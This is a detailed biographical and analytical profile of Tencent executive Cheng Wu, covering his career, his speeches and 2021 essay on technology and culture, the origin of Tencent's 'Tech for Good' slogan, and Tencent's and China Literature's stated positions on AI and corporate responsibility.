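# Cheng Wu of Tencent on technology, culture and responsibility

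## Who Cheng Wu is and where "Tech for Good" came from

Cheng Wu (程武) is a Chinese media executive. He joined the internet company Tencent in 2009, became a vice president, and ran its film company, Tencent Pictures. From April 2020 to May 2023 he was chief executive of China Literature, the online-fiction company that Tencent controls. During those years he also spoke and wrote in public about how digital technology affects culture. These speeches and articles are the main record of his views, and they contain little or nothing on artificial intelligence. Tencent wrote the slogan "Tech for Good" (科技向善) into its mission while he was a vice president, but the slogan was mostly the work of other people.

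### His names

Chinese puts the family name first, so Cheng is his surname and Wu his given name. The characters 程武 are the same in simplified and traditional script, so a search for them finds both mainland articles and Hong Kong stock-exchange documents. In English he also goes by Edward Cheng. One Tencent press release reverses the order to "Wu Cheng", as does Simply Wall St's investor-data page *Hony Media Group*, which adds that he is "also known as Edward". A photo caption in *Two Tencent Vice Presidents Step Down* (Ding, 2022) misspells his name as "Chen Wu".

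Readers of the company filings may also confuse Cheng Wu with Matthew Cheng Yun Ming, another Tencent vice president, who sat on China Literature's board during the same years. Matthew Cheng's surname is a different Chinese character, 鄭, that is spelled the same way in English.

### Career

Cheng grew up in Beijing and entered Tsinghua University in 1992 to study theoretical physics, according to *Young Talents in Shanghai* (Cang, 2020), a short, friendly profile from his first months at China Literature. He then spent more than ten years as a manager at foreign companies, including Procter & Gamble, Pepsi and Google. His official biographies confirm the physics degree and also list two executive MBAs, one from Washington University's Olin Business School and one in finance from Tsinghua.

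The fullest official account of Cheng Wu's time at Tencent is in Huayi Tencent Entertainment's Chinese-language notice of board changes, *委任非執行董事及董事會主席 首席執行官之變更 委任總裁* (2024). According to the notice, he joined in November 2009 and went on to run strategy and daily operations for Tencent's comics, literature, film and e-sports businesses. He was also responsible for marketing and public relations across the Tencent group, and for marketing and strategy in its interactive entertainment division. He became a Tencent vice president in March 2013 and chief executive of Tencent Pictures in September 2015, according to China Literature's *Annual Report 2022* (2023).

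Before he led China Literature, Cheng was a non-executive director of the company from November 2014 to October 2017, according to Webb-site's *China Literature Limited 閱文集團*, an entry in a database of Hong Kong companies. In that period, Tencent merged its own fiction business with Shanda Literature, a rival it had bought, and Cang calls Cheng a key player in the deal. Ding reported that in August 2018 Cheng also took charge of China Literature's purchase of New Classics Media, a Beijing film and television studio.

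In April 2020 Tencent, which then held 57% of China Literature, replaced the company's founding managers, including Wu Wenhui, the co-chief executive, who had founded the fiction site Qidian. Cheng became chief executive, and Hou Xiaonan, another Tencent manager, became president. A film executive quoted in Caixin's *China Literature Replaces Founding Managers With Team of Tencent Executives* (2020) thought the founders knew the original business of selling online reading better than the newer one of selling adaptation rights. Investors seem to have liked the change, since the shares rose 14.4% the next day.

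Within weeks Cheng had also joined the board of Maoyan Entertainment, a film-ticketing platform, the technology news site TechNode reported in June 2020. He remained a Tencent vice president, chief executive of Tencent Pictures and vice chairman of Huayi Tencent Entertainment, a Hong Kong-listed venture between Tencent and the film company Huayi Brothers. When he spoke in 2020 and 2021, he was both the head of a listed company and an officer of its parent, so it is often hard to tell his personal convictions from the corporate line.

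He gave up the Tencent vice presidency in mid-2022, according to Ding, but stayed on at China Literature. Tencent was then cutting costs and laying off staff, and another vice president stepped down at the same time.

His resignation from China Literature took effect on 10 May 2023. Hou succeeded him, and Cheng signed an agreement to remain as a consultant. China Literature's *Resignation of Executive Director and Change of Chief Executive Officer* (2023) gave the reason as "the change of his personal life plan". Cheng confirmed that he had no disagreement with the board and knew of nothing about the resignation that shareholders needed to hear. Such wording is nearly standard in Hong Kong filings, so it reveals little. But three years earlier, Cheng had told his profiler that he planned to stay until retirement.

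Hou, not Cheng, named AI-generated content as a future focus, in a letter to staff reported by Dou (2023) in *Tencent’s China Literature Falls After Naming Second CEO in Three Years*. The company's language model for fiction writers followed in July 2023, and China Literature's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2023* (2023), published that August, includes a long passage on generative AI. Both came under the management that took over from Cheng.

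Cheng has held no senior post at Tencent or its subsidiaries since May 2023. Huayi Tencent Entertainment, where he was already a director, made him chief executive in April 2024 and later changed its name to Hony Media Group. According to the company's *Annual Report 2025*, entertainment and media brought in only HK$230,000 of its HK$570 million in revenue, and most of the rest came from digital marketing services for drug companies. The report also describes a plan to build a business on "AI + content", in the words of the company and its chairman, John Zhao, who signed the statement. Cheng was chief executive at the time and presumably contributed to the plan, but the statement is poor evidence of what he himself thinks about AI.

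Cheng resigned as chief executive on 18 June 2026, citing work arrangements that needed more of his time, but remained an executive director, according to Hony Media Group's *Resignation of Non-Executive Director and Chairman of the Board* (2026). The company still listed him as a director in August 2026.

### What the businesses do, and what "IP" means

Chinese media executives use "IP" to mean a story, character or fictional world that a company can adapt into many products, such as a popular novel or a comic-book hero. This is narrower than the meaning in most English writing, where IP is short for intellectual property, the legal category that covers copyright, patents and trademarks. Cheng nearly always uses the narrower sense in his arguments about culture.

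Many of these stories start at China Literature (阅文集团, or Yuewen), whose sites and apps let amateur and professional writers publish novels online. Some readers pay and others read for free, and the company also earns money from advertising. According to the company's annual report, the platform added about 540,000 writers and 950,000 works in 2022. An average of 244 million people used its services each month, but only 7.9 million of them paid, at roughly 38 yuan a month each.

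That gap between the number of readers and the number who pay is one reason to look for revenue elsewhere. The annual report describes three stages. The first is "IP creation", in which writers publish stories, and what people read and pay for shows which ones are popular. In the second, "visualization", the company turns the successful stories into comics, animation, television series or films, or licenses the rights to others who do. The third is commercialization, chiefly through games and merchandise. *Battle Through the Heavens*, one of the company's best-known titles, went through all three stages. It became a long-running animated series, the company licensed it to game developers, and several editions of toy sculptures based on it brought in more than 20 million yuan of sales in 2022.

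The businesses Cheng ran fit along this chain. Tencent's comics arm publishes comics online, including adaptations of China Literature's novels; the two had launched more than 230 such comics by the end of 2022. Tencent Pictures invests in and produces films and series. New Classics Media gave China Literature its own studio, so it could make series instead of only selling the rights. Maoyan sells cinema tickets. Tencent called this use of one story or character across novels, comics, films and games Pan-Entertainment (泛娱乐). In 2018 Cheng introduced its successor, Neo-Culture Creativity (新文创), under which stories were meant to have cultural as well as commercial value.

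His commercial case for the model rested mostly on market size. He told Cang that electronic books in China were worth only tens of billions of yuan a year, compared with 60 billion for films, 150 to 200 billion for television drama and 400 billion for games. A company that owns a novel but earns money only from its readers is therefore limited to the smallest of these four markets. He added that the returns come slowly, since a high-quality film or series takes at least three years to make.

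China Literature's accounts support the first half of this argument better than they support any claim that Cheng transformed the company. The shift was well under way before he arrived. Caixin reported that IP revenue more than tripled in the second half of 2019, to 3.33 billion yuan, compared with 2.05 billion from everything else, which put IP at about 62% of the total. In 2022, his last full year, IP and related business made up 43%. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because one covers half a year and income from series and films varies with release dates, but they don't show a steady climb.

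Profit is similarly hard to interpret. The company lost about 4.5 billion yuan in 2020, made 1.8 billion in 2021 and made 608 million in 2022. Dou reported the 2022 result as a plunge of 67%. Much of that fall occurred because a one-off gain of 1.1 billion yuan from selling an investment had raised the 2021 figure. On the company's own adjusted measure, profit rose by about a tenth in 2022.

TechNode noted in 2020 that the move toward film and television licensing had also alienated some authors and fans. Writers also had an interest in who controlled the adaptations of their work, which is relevant when Cheng speaks of stories as a shared cultural good.

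### Where the slogan came from

"Tech for Good" translates 科技向善, literally "technology toward the good". The phrase started as the name of a research project at the Tencent Research Institute, the company's in-house policy research body. Jason Si (司晓), a doctor of law who is the institute's dean and a Tencent vice president, began the project, according to *Jason Si*, CUHK Law's biography in Chinese and English. The biography gives the project's purpose as "promoting positive interaction between technology and society". Its English text calls the project "Tech for Social Good", but its Chinese text uses the same four characters as the company slogan.

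Writers date the slogan to either 2018 or 2019, probably because they have different events in mind. The institute launched its project in 2018, when "Tech for Good" was a theme for research and discussion and did not bind the rest of the company. In May 2019, at the Digital China Summit in Fuzhou, Pony Ma (Ma Huateng), Tencent's co-founder and chief executive, said he hoped the phrase would become part of Tencent's vision and mission. Tencent adopted it on 11 November 2019, the company's twenty-first anniversary, in a new mission statement that reads in English "Value for Users, Tech for Good".

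Cheng introduced Neo-Culture Creativity in 2018, the year before Tencent changed its mission. When he argued that year that technology should serve culture, he was not repeating an official formula, because Tencent did not yet have one. From November 2019 it is harder to tell whether he was giving his own view, since any Tencent executive who praised the social uses of technology was also speaking in line with the company's stated mission.

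The dependable evidence credits Si with the project and Ma with its adoption, but does not establish whether Cheng helped create the slogan. Si's biography does not mention Cheng, and the accounts of Cheng's career in the stock-exchange filings do not mention the slogan. Those accounts are brief lists of posts, though, so the omission is only weak evidence that he had no role. The filings also list him as in charge of marketing and public relations for the whole group, and an executive in that position could easily have helped publicise a new mission. However, Huayi Tencent Entertainment gives no dates for that responsibility, and publicising a phrase is different from coming up with it.

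Cheng was most directly responsible for a different mission, that of China Literature. The company published a new mission, vision and strategy in June 2021, a little over a year after he took over, and lists this in the history on Yuewen's *About Us* page. By August 2023 it described that mission as to ["create good stories that will live forever"](#).

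## What he said and wrote about technology and culture

Between April 2018 and June 2021, Cheng gave at least seven talks on technology and culture and published an essay on the subject under his own name. Company releases and press reports quote a few sentences from most of the talks. Among these texts, he develops an argument at length only in the essay.

### From Pan-Entertainment to Neo-Culture Creativity

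Cheng introduced Neo-Culture Creativity in a speech at UP2018, a two-day Tencent conference in Beijing in April 2018. It replaced Pan-Entertainment, a strategy he had proposed in 2011, according to a profile posted by Hangzhou Normal University (2021). The fullest account of the speech is Tencent's release *Five Tencent Businesses Announce Pan-Entertainment Upgrades to Neo-Culture Creativity* (2018), which includes several quotations from him but is not a transcript.

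The stated aim was for cultural and industrial value to support each other, so that Tencent could produce digital culture more efficiently and develop IP more systematically. The reasoning seems to be that a story with cultural standing lasts longer and sells in more forms, and the income then pays for more ambitious work.

Cheng claimed that the new strategy improved on the old one by paying more systematic attention to the value of IP and by improving how companies create it. Tencent's English wording of the first change is vague ("the value construct of intellectual property"), but RADII's *Tencent Eyes Entertainment Expansion with “Neo-Culture Creativity” Strategy* (2018) translates it as a focus on "cultural value", which fits the rest of the speech.

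He then set out five points:

- "New standards": judge IP by its industrial and cultural worth together.
- "New communities": work with a wider range of cultural partners. (Tencent's release has "cultural mainframes", apparently an odd translation of 主体, which here means something like "participants".)
- "New experiences": give audiences a richer and more integrated digital experience.
- "New possibilities": watch cutting-edge technology and prepare for it.
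- Patience.

Technology is a small part of this list. It is the medium for the third point and something to watch in the fourth, and in the quoted passages Cheng did not discuss its effects on its users. He said more about patience. Culture, he said, "is a product of time", and even one good work takes many years. This was also a business argument, as he showed two years later when he told Cang how long a good film or series takes to make.

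It is hard to tell how demanding the new cultural standard was. Cheng said that film and television companies "must also bear the greater cultural values", and Tencent Pictures sorted its titles into five cultural series. One of these, "International Expedition", included *Warcraft*, *Wonder Woman* and a King Kong film, which suggests that the standard excluded very little.

### Museums and murals, 2018 and 2019

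Cheng's language became more public-spirited later in 2018, when he spoke about heritage. On 22 October he spoke at the Palace Museum in Beijing, where Tencent was marking three years of joint projects. Tencent (2018) quoted him in another release, *The Palace Museum & Tencent Witness Achievements in Ten Fields*. He called the revival of traditional culture an opportunity and "a historic responsibility", described Tencent's part in it as a social service, and promised to "boost social progress".

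Users downloaded Palace Museum emojis more than 40 million times in a month, and players of a dress-up game could put their characters in Qing dynasty court dress. The emojis and costumes promoted Tencent's products at least as much as the museum. Tencent's cloud business also stored backup copies of the museum's digital images, which is useful for conservation.

A month later, on 25 November, Cheng appeared on stage with Wang Xudong at the Tengyun Summit, Tencent's forum on technology and the humanities. Wang was director of the Dunhuang Academy, which looks after the painted Buddhist caves at Dunhuang in north-west China. Cheng said that the purpose of digital preservation was "not to save the traditional culture" but to let it bloom again, according to China Daily's *Tencent summit explores the blending of cultural tradition and technology* (2018). He added that digital technology was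 not only a tool for representing old culture but "also a way to create new culture".

If technology creates new culture rather than only reproducing a mural, a cartoon or game costume based on the mural can count as a success, just as a faithful copy can. Tencent then becomes a maker of culture as well as an archivist. The press report includes nothing from Cheng on who should judge whether such a work distorts the original.

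His example was a programme called "Digital Supporters", named after the patrons who paid for the caves more than 1,650 years ago. Users watched short videos on their phones and could win a "smart tip", a piece of everyday advice with a detail from a mural. According to Tencent's *Achievements of the “Digital Supporters” Program* (2018), each tip won meant a donation of 0.9 yuan to digital preservation of the caves. China Daily put the audience at more than two million in the first two hours. Cheng and Wang also predicted that within twenty years people would be able to see all of Dunhuang, and contribute to new work based on it, without leaving home.

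At the next UP conference, in March 2019, Cheng called Neo-Culture Creativity a "new experiment" (新实验) in cultural production, according to the *Economic Information Daily*'s *数字文化万亿市场空间正待开启* (2019). The article also lists cloud computing, AI and mini-programs (small apps that run inside WeChat) among the tools Tencent had used. That sentence may be the reporter's own or a paraphrase of Cheng, but either way it only names tools. Tencent's English-language release, *UP2019* (2019), quotes the games executive Gao Li but not Cheng.

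### Speeches in 2020 and 2021

Cheng took up a new theme, the pandemic, at a summit Tencent held in Beijing in late November 2020 on the "fluid boundary" between science and culture. He said technology and culture were "both indispensable forces in the development of human society", and that COVID-19 had made the value of both more visible. He gave the example of musicians who recorded videos at home to cheer people up. Xu (2020) reported these remarks in a press article, *Celebrities discuss 'fluid boundary' between science, culture*.

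In May 2021 he spoke at the opening of the European Humanities Conference in Portugal. Forbes China's *2021 Tengyun Summit has come to a successful conclusion* (2021), which circulates in a rough English translation, reported that he shared Tencent's thinking on Neo-Culture Creativity with more than 3,000 experts and scholars. The article covers the speech in a single sentence and does not describe his argument.

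The same article is the main source for his speech at the Tengyun Summit in Shanghai on 8 June 2021, where he summed up three years of Neo-Culture Creativity. He said that it should take root in traditional culture, develop local IP and "tell Chinese stories well". To do this, he wanted openness and an "ecosystem" in which many people create together. He said that people's well-being was both the starting point and the ultimate goal, and that Tencent should therefore "empower people with technology, nurture people with services, and nourish people with works".

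The first answer used language common at the event. Another speaker, Ren Zhonglun of the Shanghai Film Association, said the most fundamental guiding principle of Chinese film was to tell Chinese stories well. The third answer is more distinctive and comes closer than anything else in the speeches to a view on what technology is for, but this reading depends on one translated paraphrase. A second press report, *Tencent seeks to tell better stories about China* (He, 2021), confirms the first answer with a direct quotation and the second in summary. On the third, it reports only that Cheng stressed using technology "to empower and educate readers" and does not mention well-being. The two accounts are compatible, but relying on the exact wording would be unwise.

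### The 2021 essay

In January 2021, *HAS Magazine* published Cheng's signed essay, *Using Technology and Culture to Create New Hope*, in an issue titled "Between Anxiety and Hope". Cheng wrote that the pandemic had cut people off from one another and shut as many as 1.5 billion children out of school, and that psychologists were warning that the mental anguish might prove harder to fight than the virus. Meanwhile, he wrote, people were forming new connections online every day. From this he drew his main claim, that culture, with the help of technology, "may be the best antidote" to anxiety and uncertainty.

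He supported the claim with three Tencent projects. The first was the Mogao Caves Cloud Museum, a mini-program that Tencent and the Dunhuang Academy launched during the pandemic. It sent users a digitised mural and its Buddhist fable each day. Users could also voice short animations of the murals, alone or with family and friends, and share the results. Cheng voiced the storyteller in a fable about good and evil. The museum had received more than 21 million visits, and he credited social media with much of that. He argued that social media platforms are new in history because they combine private conversation with mass communication, so traditional culture can spread further than before.

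The second project was *Joy of Life*, a television series adapted from an online novel. Cheng said it had entertained families stuck at home and drawn more than 16 billion views. Its hero, Fan Xian, leaves a small coastal town to find out what happened to his parents and keeps his sense of justice through hardship. In Cheng's view, Fan embodied an ideal that Chinese intellectuals had admired for centuries, and the adaptation had enriched the work and brought that ideal to people who had never read the book.

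His third example was the game *Honor of Kings*. In July 2020 Tencent released a version set in the Three Kingdoms period (220 to 280 AD), and the developers consulted experts on the politics, town planning and daily life of the time. One was the historian Ge Jianxiong, who told Cheng's readers that games should stay "true to historical values, but not confined to historical facts". This seems inconsistent with Cheng's statement that the experts were there to make every detail accurate. Cheng wrote that players especially liked the game's treatment of history, and that Tencent wanted games to be a good influence on people's lives.

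Cheng then contrasted people born in the 1970s and 1980s, who grew up with little television, with their children, who were born into the internet age. He cited the American anthropologist Margaret Mead for the idea that older people must now learn from younger ones, and argued that innovative use of technology could make traditional culture "cool" to young people.

Cheng ended the essay with its broadest claims. "Historically, technology and culture have never been on opposing sides," he wrote. He said that only culture can give new meaning to science and technology, and that only the two together can lead to a harmonious world that "respects human dignity". This implies that technology does not supply its own purpose, an interesting position for a technology executive. But he asserted it in two sentences and did not say what a company should do differently if it is true.

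### How well the argument holds up

Most of Cheng's evidence concerns reach. The 21 million visits to the Cloud Museum show how often people opened it, but not whether they learned anything or felt less anxious afterwards. The *Joy of Life* figure equals more than eleven views for every person in China, so it presumably counts repeated plays and separate episodes. Cheng's central claim was that the projects relieved anxiety. To show this, he would have needed something like a survey of users' moods, ideally compared with the moods of people who spent the lockdowns doing something else, though that is a lot to ask of a short magazine essay.

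Ai, Chiu and Ho (2024) provide a little outside evidence on the Dunhuang projects. They analysed posts on Weibo, a Chinese microblogging site, about the interactive products, games and music, and found particular interest in the landscapes and the dubbing, among other features. This fits Cheng's view that people enjoy taking part, but it only measures interest among people who chose to post.

The three main cases are also all Tencent's own, chosen by an executive responsible for its public relations. Even the industry report he cited on the growth of digital culture came partly from Tencent. Two of the cases grew out of plans made before the pandemic. Tencent and the Dunhuang Academy signed their partnership in December 2017, and *Joy of Life* was on Tencent's list of adaptations at UP2018. The pandemic probably enlarged the audience for both, but they are better described as products of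 an existing strategy than as responses to a crisis.

Cheng did not mention money in connection with the dubbing films either. According to an entry in the Cannes Lions advertising awards, users paid 1 yuan per viewing and the films took in 6.2 million yuan. The charge may well have served a good cause, since the entry explains that restoring the murals depends on ticket income and that the site had closed. But the entry also shows that the project was a paid product and an advertising campaign as well as a gift to anxious people at home.

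The largest gap in Cheng's writing is harm, since he wrote nothing about people, especially children, who play games too much. He noted that the number of gamers in China had grown from 100 million to more than 600 million in ten years, and took this as a sign that games had moved to the centre of cultural life. Tencent was aware of the problem, since Gao Li had presented new parental controls for minors at UP2018, where Cheng launched his strategy. Cheng also did not consider people without good internet access. *Neo-Culture Creativity Builds a Creative Ecosystem Full of Creativity and Vitality* (Li, 2021), a sympathetic article from May 2021, at least describes the digital divide as a problem for governments and companies to solve together.

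Other speakers at Tencent's own summit had just given reasons to doubt the claim that technology and culture have never been opposed. The writer Li Jingze joked that if the Tang dynasty poet Du Fu had owned a smartphone, at least a quarter of his poems would not exist, because so many are about missing home and friends. Ge, the historian Cheng quoted on games, made a similar point about the Song dynasty poet Su Shi, who wrote well-known poems about missing his brother. The novelist Zhang Wei countered that the internet had let far more people publish, as Xu also reported. A weaker claim is consistent with all these remarks, namely that technology changes which works people create, with losses as well as gains.

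Two details in the essay also look wrong. Cheng gave WeChat more than 1.2 billion "active daily users" and QQ, Tencent's older messaging app, 647 million. These are probably monthly totals, which Tencent normally reports for both apps. He also attributed to Mead the term "Post-Figurative Culture" for a society in which the old learn from the young. In *Culture and Commitment* (1970), Mead called that "prefigurative" and used "postfigurative" for the reverse, where children learn mainly from their elders. The mistaken term still suits all three of his examples, in which the elders learn which new medium to use but pass on their own tradition to the young.

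### How his emphasis changed

The clearest comparison is between the two Tengyun speeches, because the forum was the same. In November 2018 Cheng said the purpose of digital preservation was to let traditional culture bloom again. In June 2021 he said the purpose of Neo-Culture Creativity was people's well-being. The beneficiary had changed from the culture to the people who encounter it. The essay's concern for anxiety and human dignity puts it closer to the 2021 speech. At UP2018, by contrast, he had talked mainly about better IP and more efficient production.

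There are several reasons not to make too much of Cheng's public-spirited language in 2021. He was already speaking of responsibility and social progress at the Palace Museum in October 2018. The pandemic gave every executive a reason to talk about hope and comfort, and by then he was also speaking under Tencent's "Tech for Good" mission. His theme of joining technology to culture stayed the same throughout and may be a personal conviction. As a physics student he helped lead a drama group, and his Hangzhou Normal University profile describes him as a believer in combining science and art.

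Cheng's emphasis also varied with his audience. Days before the 2021 Tengyun speech, he announced a new strategy for China Literature, which uSMART's *阅文(00772.HK)宣布战略升级 搭建影视联合生产体系三驾马车* summarised for investors. He spoke of more than nine million writers, joint film production with Tencent Pictures and New Classics Media, committees to manage IP, and plans for merchandise, but well-being does not appear in the summary. Within a week, he presented the same business first as a chain of IP products and then as a service to human well-being. With so few texts, it is impossible to say how much of the change since 2018 was a change of mind.

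## What he and Tencent said about AI, algorithms and company responsibility

Cheng expresses no view on AI ethics, AI risk or algorithms in his 2021 essay, the press coverage of his speeches or his comments on China Literature's results, and he does not use the phrase "Tech for Good" in any of them. But most of his Chinese speeches are available only as a few quoted sentences, if at all, so he may well have discussed AI on other occasions.

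### AI and algorithms at China Literature

China Literature's 2022 results were a natural occasion for Cheng to address AI as the head of a publishing company. The company announced them on 16 March 2023, three and a half months after OpenAI released ChatGPT (China Literature, 2023). In his comment, Cheng said that users, the media and investors now agreed that growth "at the cost of quality and efficiency" could not last. He then discussed drama series, films and the adaptation of stories. The business review in the Hong Kong exchange version, *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended December 31, 2022*, does not mention AI.

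The chairman, James Mitchell, also did not mention generative AI in his statement of the same date in China Literature's annual report. By August 2023, three months after Cheng resigned, Mitchell was writing about it in some detail. Both men probably left it out in March more because the subject was new to the company's management than because of any view of Cheng's own.

Algorithms were part of the business throughout his tenure. In its 2020 results, China Literature (2021) reported that it had improved its "recommendation system", the software that selects books to show each reader, so that users found books they liked more quickly. Its editors were also using big-data tools to screen and develop new work. The average paying reader spent 34.7 yuan a month in 2020, up from 25.3 yuan the year before, an increase the company attributed partly to the recommendation system. A year later, China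 Literature (2022) listed "recommendation efficiency" among the reasons for a record 248.6 million monthly users.

In both releases, algorithms appear only as a way to serve readers and earn more from them. The platform held 13.9 million works at the end of 2020, so its recommendations must have strongly influenced which writers found an audience and made money. They may also have steered readers toward more of what they already read. Neither release discusses these effects, but companies write results announcements for investors, and few would raise such questions there. Cheng's own comments don't mention the recommendation system. The rest of the text is unsigned, so it is weak evidence of what he thought about algorithms, though good evidence of how his company used them.

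### Who spoke for Tencent on AI

Other executives set out Tencent's position on AI. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in September 2018, Pony Ma proposed four requirements, that AI should be knowable, controllable, usable and reliable. Jason Si of the Tencent Research Institute developed them into an English formula, ARCC:

- Available: AI should benefit as many people as possible and treat them fairly.
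- Reliable: it should work safely, withstand attacks and protect people's data.
- Comprehensible: people should be able to get an explanation of how a system reaches its decisions.
- Controllable: humans should stay in charge of it and be able to prevent serious harm.

Seng Yee Lau, another senior Tencent executive, gave a speech called "AI for Good" in Dubai the following year.

Tencent Research Institute's *Tech for Good*, an English summary of the project, defines the slogan's aim as using technology "for a good rather than bad purpose". The institute divides this into two tasks, which are to release the potential of new technology so that it benefits most people, and to make sure, through responsible products and services, that people do not misuse it. The summary dates the work from 2017, so the institute seems to have been using the idea before 2018, the year usually given for the project's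 launch. It also quotes Tony Zhang, one of Tencent's founders, who called Tech for Good a "product ability". He presumably meant that good intentions are of little use unless product designers know how to act on them.

Tencent's leaders sometimes used the slogan without talking about risk. When Ma repeated it in an audio appearance at the same Shanghai conference in July 2021, his example was a project with China's National Astronomical Observatory to search for new stars. This was an attractive and uncontroversial use of AI, as the Dunhuang murals were for Cheng. The South China Morning Post's *Tencent boss Pony Ma promotes ‘tech for good’ at Shanghai AI conference* noted that Beijing was then putting pressure on the big technology companies, and suggested that Ma's appearance could be a sign that he was in favour with the government.

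Tencent's fullest current statement is an undated page of Responsible AI Principles. The first principle is that AI should always serve humanity, in line with the Tech for Good mission. This is a statement of purpose, and it would be hard to show that the company had broken it. The second commits Tencent to keep improving how it manages risk in privacy, data security, algorithmic fairness and the misuse of technology.

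Under the third principle, Tencent says it has a system for finding and responding to risks during research, deployment and operation, and that it sets "safety red lines". A red line is a limit that a company promises not to cross, such as a capability it will not release. But Tencent does not say on the page where its red lines are, who decides whether a product has crossed one, or what happens then, so an outsider can't check whether it keeps the promise.

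Under the fourth principle, Tencent promises to tell users what its AI can and cannot do, with "clear explanations or identifiers". This is the easiest of the five for ordinary users to check, because they can see whether a label is there. Under the fifth, it promises to work with the rest of the industry on technical standards and responsible use. All but the first principle deal more with procedures than the 2018 formula did, which makes them more useful, but the page sets no targets and does not provide for outside audits.

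Chinese companies have also begun to make public promises about their algorithms. In March 2025, senior executives from Tencent, Alibaba, JD.com, Douyin and other firms spoke about improving their algorithms at the China Internet Media Forum in Nanning, and the topic topped Weibo's list of popular searches, according to China Daily's *Algorithm discussion goes viral* (2025). Cheng had left Tencent's management by then.

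Si has continued to speak on AI, including in a keynote on how technology is changing the workplace at a forum in May 2026 (HKU Faculty of Law, *AI&S (AI & Society) Forum 2026*, 2026). He leads Tencent's policy research on platform governance and frontier technology, according to CUHK Law. This suggests an ordinary explanation for the gap in Cheng's record, which is that Tencent already had a specialist in AI policy and Cheng's job was to talk about films, novels and heritage.

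### Benefits and risks

In the institute's terms, Cheng wrote about spreading the benefits of technology but did not discuss its misuse. He was also confident about where technology leads, writing near the end of his 2021 essay that culture is "bound to progress with the help of science and technology". The ARCC formula makes little sense on that assumption, because there is no need to insist on controlling something that will improve matters anyway. But Cheng was writing for a humanities magazine about how to find hope in a pandemic, where a discussion of software safety would have been out of place, so the essay is not evidence that he disagreed with Ma or Si.

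Tencent has since combined the two subjects to some extent. In the contents list of its social value report, *腾讯可持续社会价值报告 2025* (2025), Tencent calls "AI for good" (AI向善) the inevitable extension of Tech for Good. The opening illustration shows the character for "person" as it appears on an oracle bone, one of the inscribed bones that carry the earliest known Chinese writing. According to the caption, Tencent uses AI to help people read and find the fragments. This would have fit easily into Cheng's 2018 speeches, but there is no sign that he had any part in it.

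### Responsibility in the companies he ran

China Literature's results are more specific about responsibility than Cheng's speeches, most clearly on piracy. In the second half of 2021, the company began working with writers and other firms, with official support, on a better system for stopping websites that copied its novels. In its 2022 results, it called this "an important social responsibility" and argued that the work protected creative people well beyond the company.

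Fighting piracy was also very good for business. Over a 30-day period, about 40% of new users on Qidian Reading, the company's main paid app, came from pirate sites. The app's revenue grew by more than 30% in 2022, and its monthly users were up 80% in December from a year earlier. Writers probably gained too, because their income depends on readers who pay. But because the work was so profitable, it is weak evidence of how the company would behave if acting responsibly cost it money.

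The treatment of writers is a harder test, since better terms for them can mean lower profits for the platform. A dispute over authors' contracts broke out in 2020, the year Cheng took charge. China Literature did not mention the dispute in its results for that year, but it listed related changes. A new system of graded contracts let writers choose how to work with the company, and they could also choose their own editors. The company also promised them better welfare and stronger protection for their rights.

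According to the same release, some "platinum" writers, the company's most successful authors, had left and then returned because of the changes. Their return suggests the new terms were better, at least for writers with the bargaining power to leave. The release has no figures on what the other nine million or so writers earned before and after, and the company had an obvious interest in describing the matter as settled.

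Cheng linked business to social value in March 2022, when he commented on the 2021 results. He said that "reading for all" had appeared in the Chinese government's annual work report for the ninth time, and that the policy gave China Literature good long-term prospects. He said the company and its partners would help achieve this goal, which would "ultimately generate both commercial and social value". So he took his definition of social value largely from the state's cultural policy, and he did not suggest that commercial and social value might conflict.

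### The 2022 reorganisation of Tencent Pictures

In February 2022, a month before that comment, Tencent reorganised Tencent Pictures, which Cheng ran, and made social responsibility its first goal. That is an unusual priority for a film company.

Cheng may have believed in the new goal, as his speeches since 2018 suggest. Some of the company's work already fitted it. *A Lifelong Journey*, a series in the Tencent Pictures Prime line, aired that winter. It was adapted from a novel by Liang Xiaosheng that had won the Mao Dun Prize, one of China's main literary awards. China Literature reported that the series had the best prime-time ratings in eight years on CCTV-1, the main state channel. Dramas take years to make, so Cheng's teams must have chosen this one well before the reorganisation.

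The other explanation is compliance. Press reports connected the change with regulatory pressure, and by early 2022 the government had been tightening its control of internet and entertainment companies for more than a year. The parent company had also moved first. On 19 April 2021, Tencent announced that "sustainable social value" would become part of the foundation of the whole group, alongside its consumer and industrial internet businesses. Tencent's ninth social responsibility report, from the same year, describes sharing social value and improving social well-being as the primary goal (首要目标) of the organisation's development.

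It is hard to treat the goal as Cheng's own idea, because Tencent Pictures was adopting a priority that the group had set ten months earlier. Compliance better explains the timing and the wording. Cheng may still have been sincere. He had talked about cultural duty for four years and may have welcomed a policy that ranked it first, and a series like *A Lifelong Journey* satisfied regulators, audiences and investors at once. Turning down a profitable project on grounds of social responsibility would be better evidence, but there is no public example of Tencent Pictures doing so. Cheng also had little time to show what the new goal meant in practice, because he gave up his Tencent vice presidency a few months later.

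### China Literature's AI policy after Cheng

China Literature began to explain its position on AI in its *中期報告2023* (2023), the interim report for the first half of that year. Mitchell, the chairman, expected that future rules might stop people from using generative AI to imitate writers, and might allow developers to train models on a work only with permission from its author and copyright holder. He observed that AI-written books on Amazon's Kindle store often carried no label and had clearly lower ratings than books by people, and said the company's partnership with human writers would remain its foundation. In the chief executive's report, Cheng's successor Hou Xiaonan focused more on production. Hou wrote that turning novels quickly into audio, video and merchandise lowers costs and raises the chance of a hit, and that AI-generated content created opportunities to do this.

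Peng (2023) reported in *More Advanced AI Is Needed to Further Promote Chinese Literature Overseas* that AI had made it much cheaper to translate Chinese novels for foreign readers. But that December Yang Chen, a China Literature vice president, said AI still could not accurately translate terms unique to Chinese culture.
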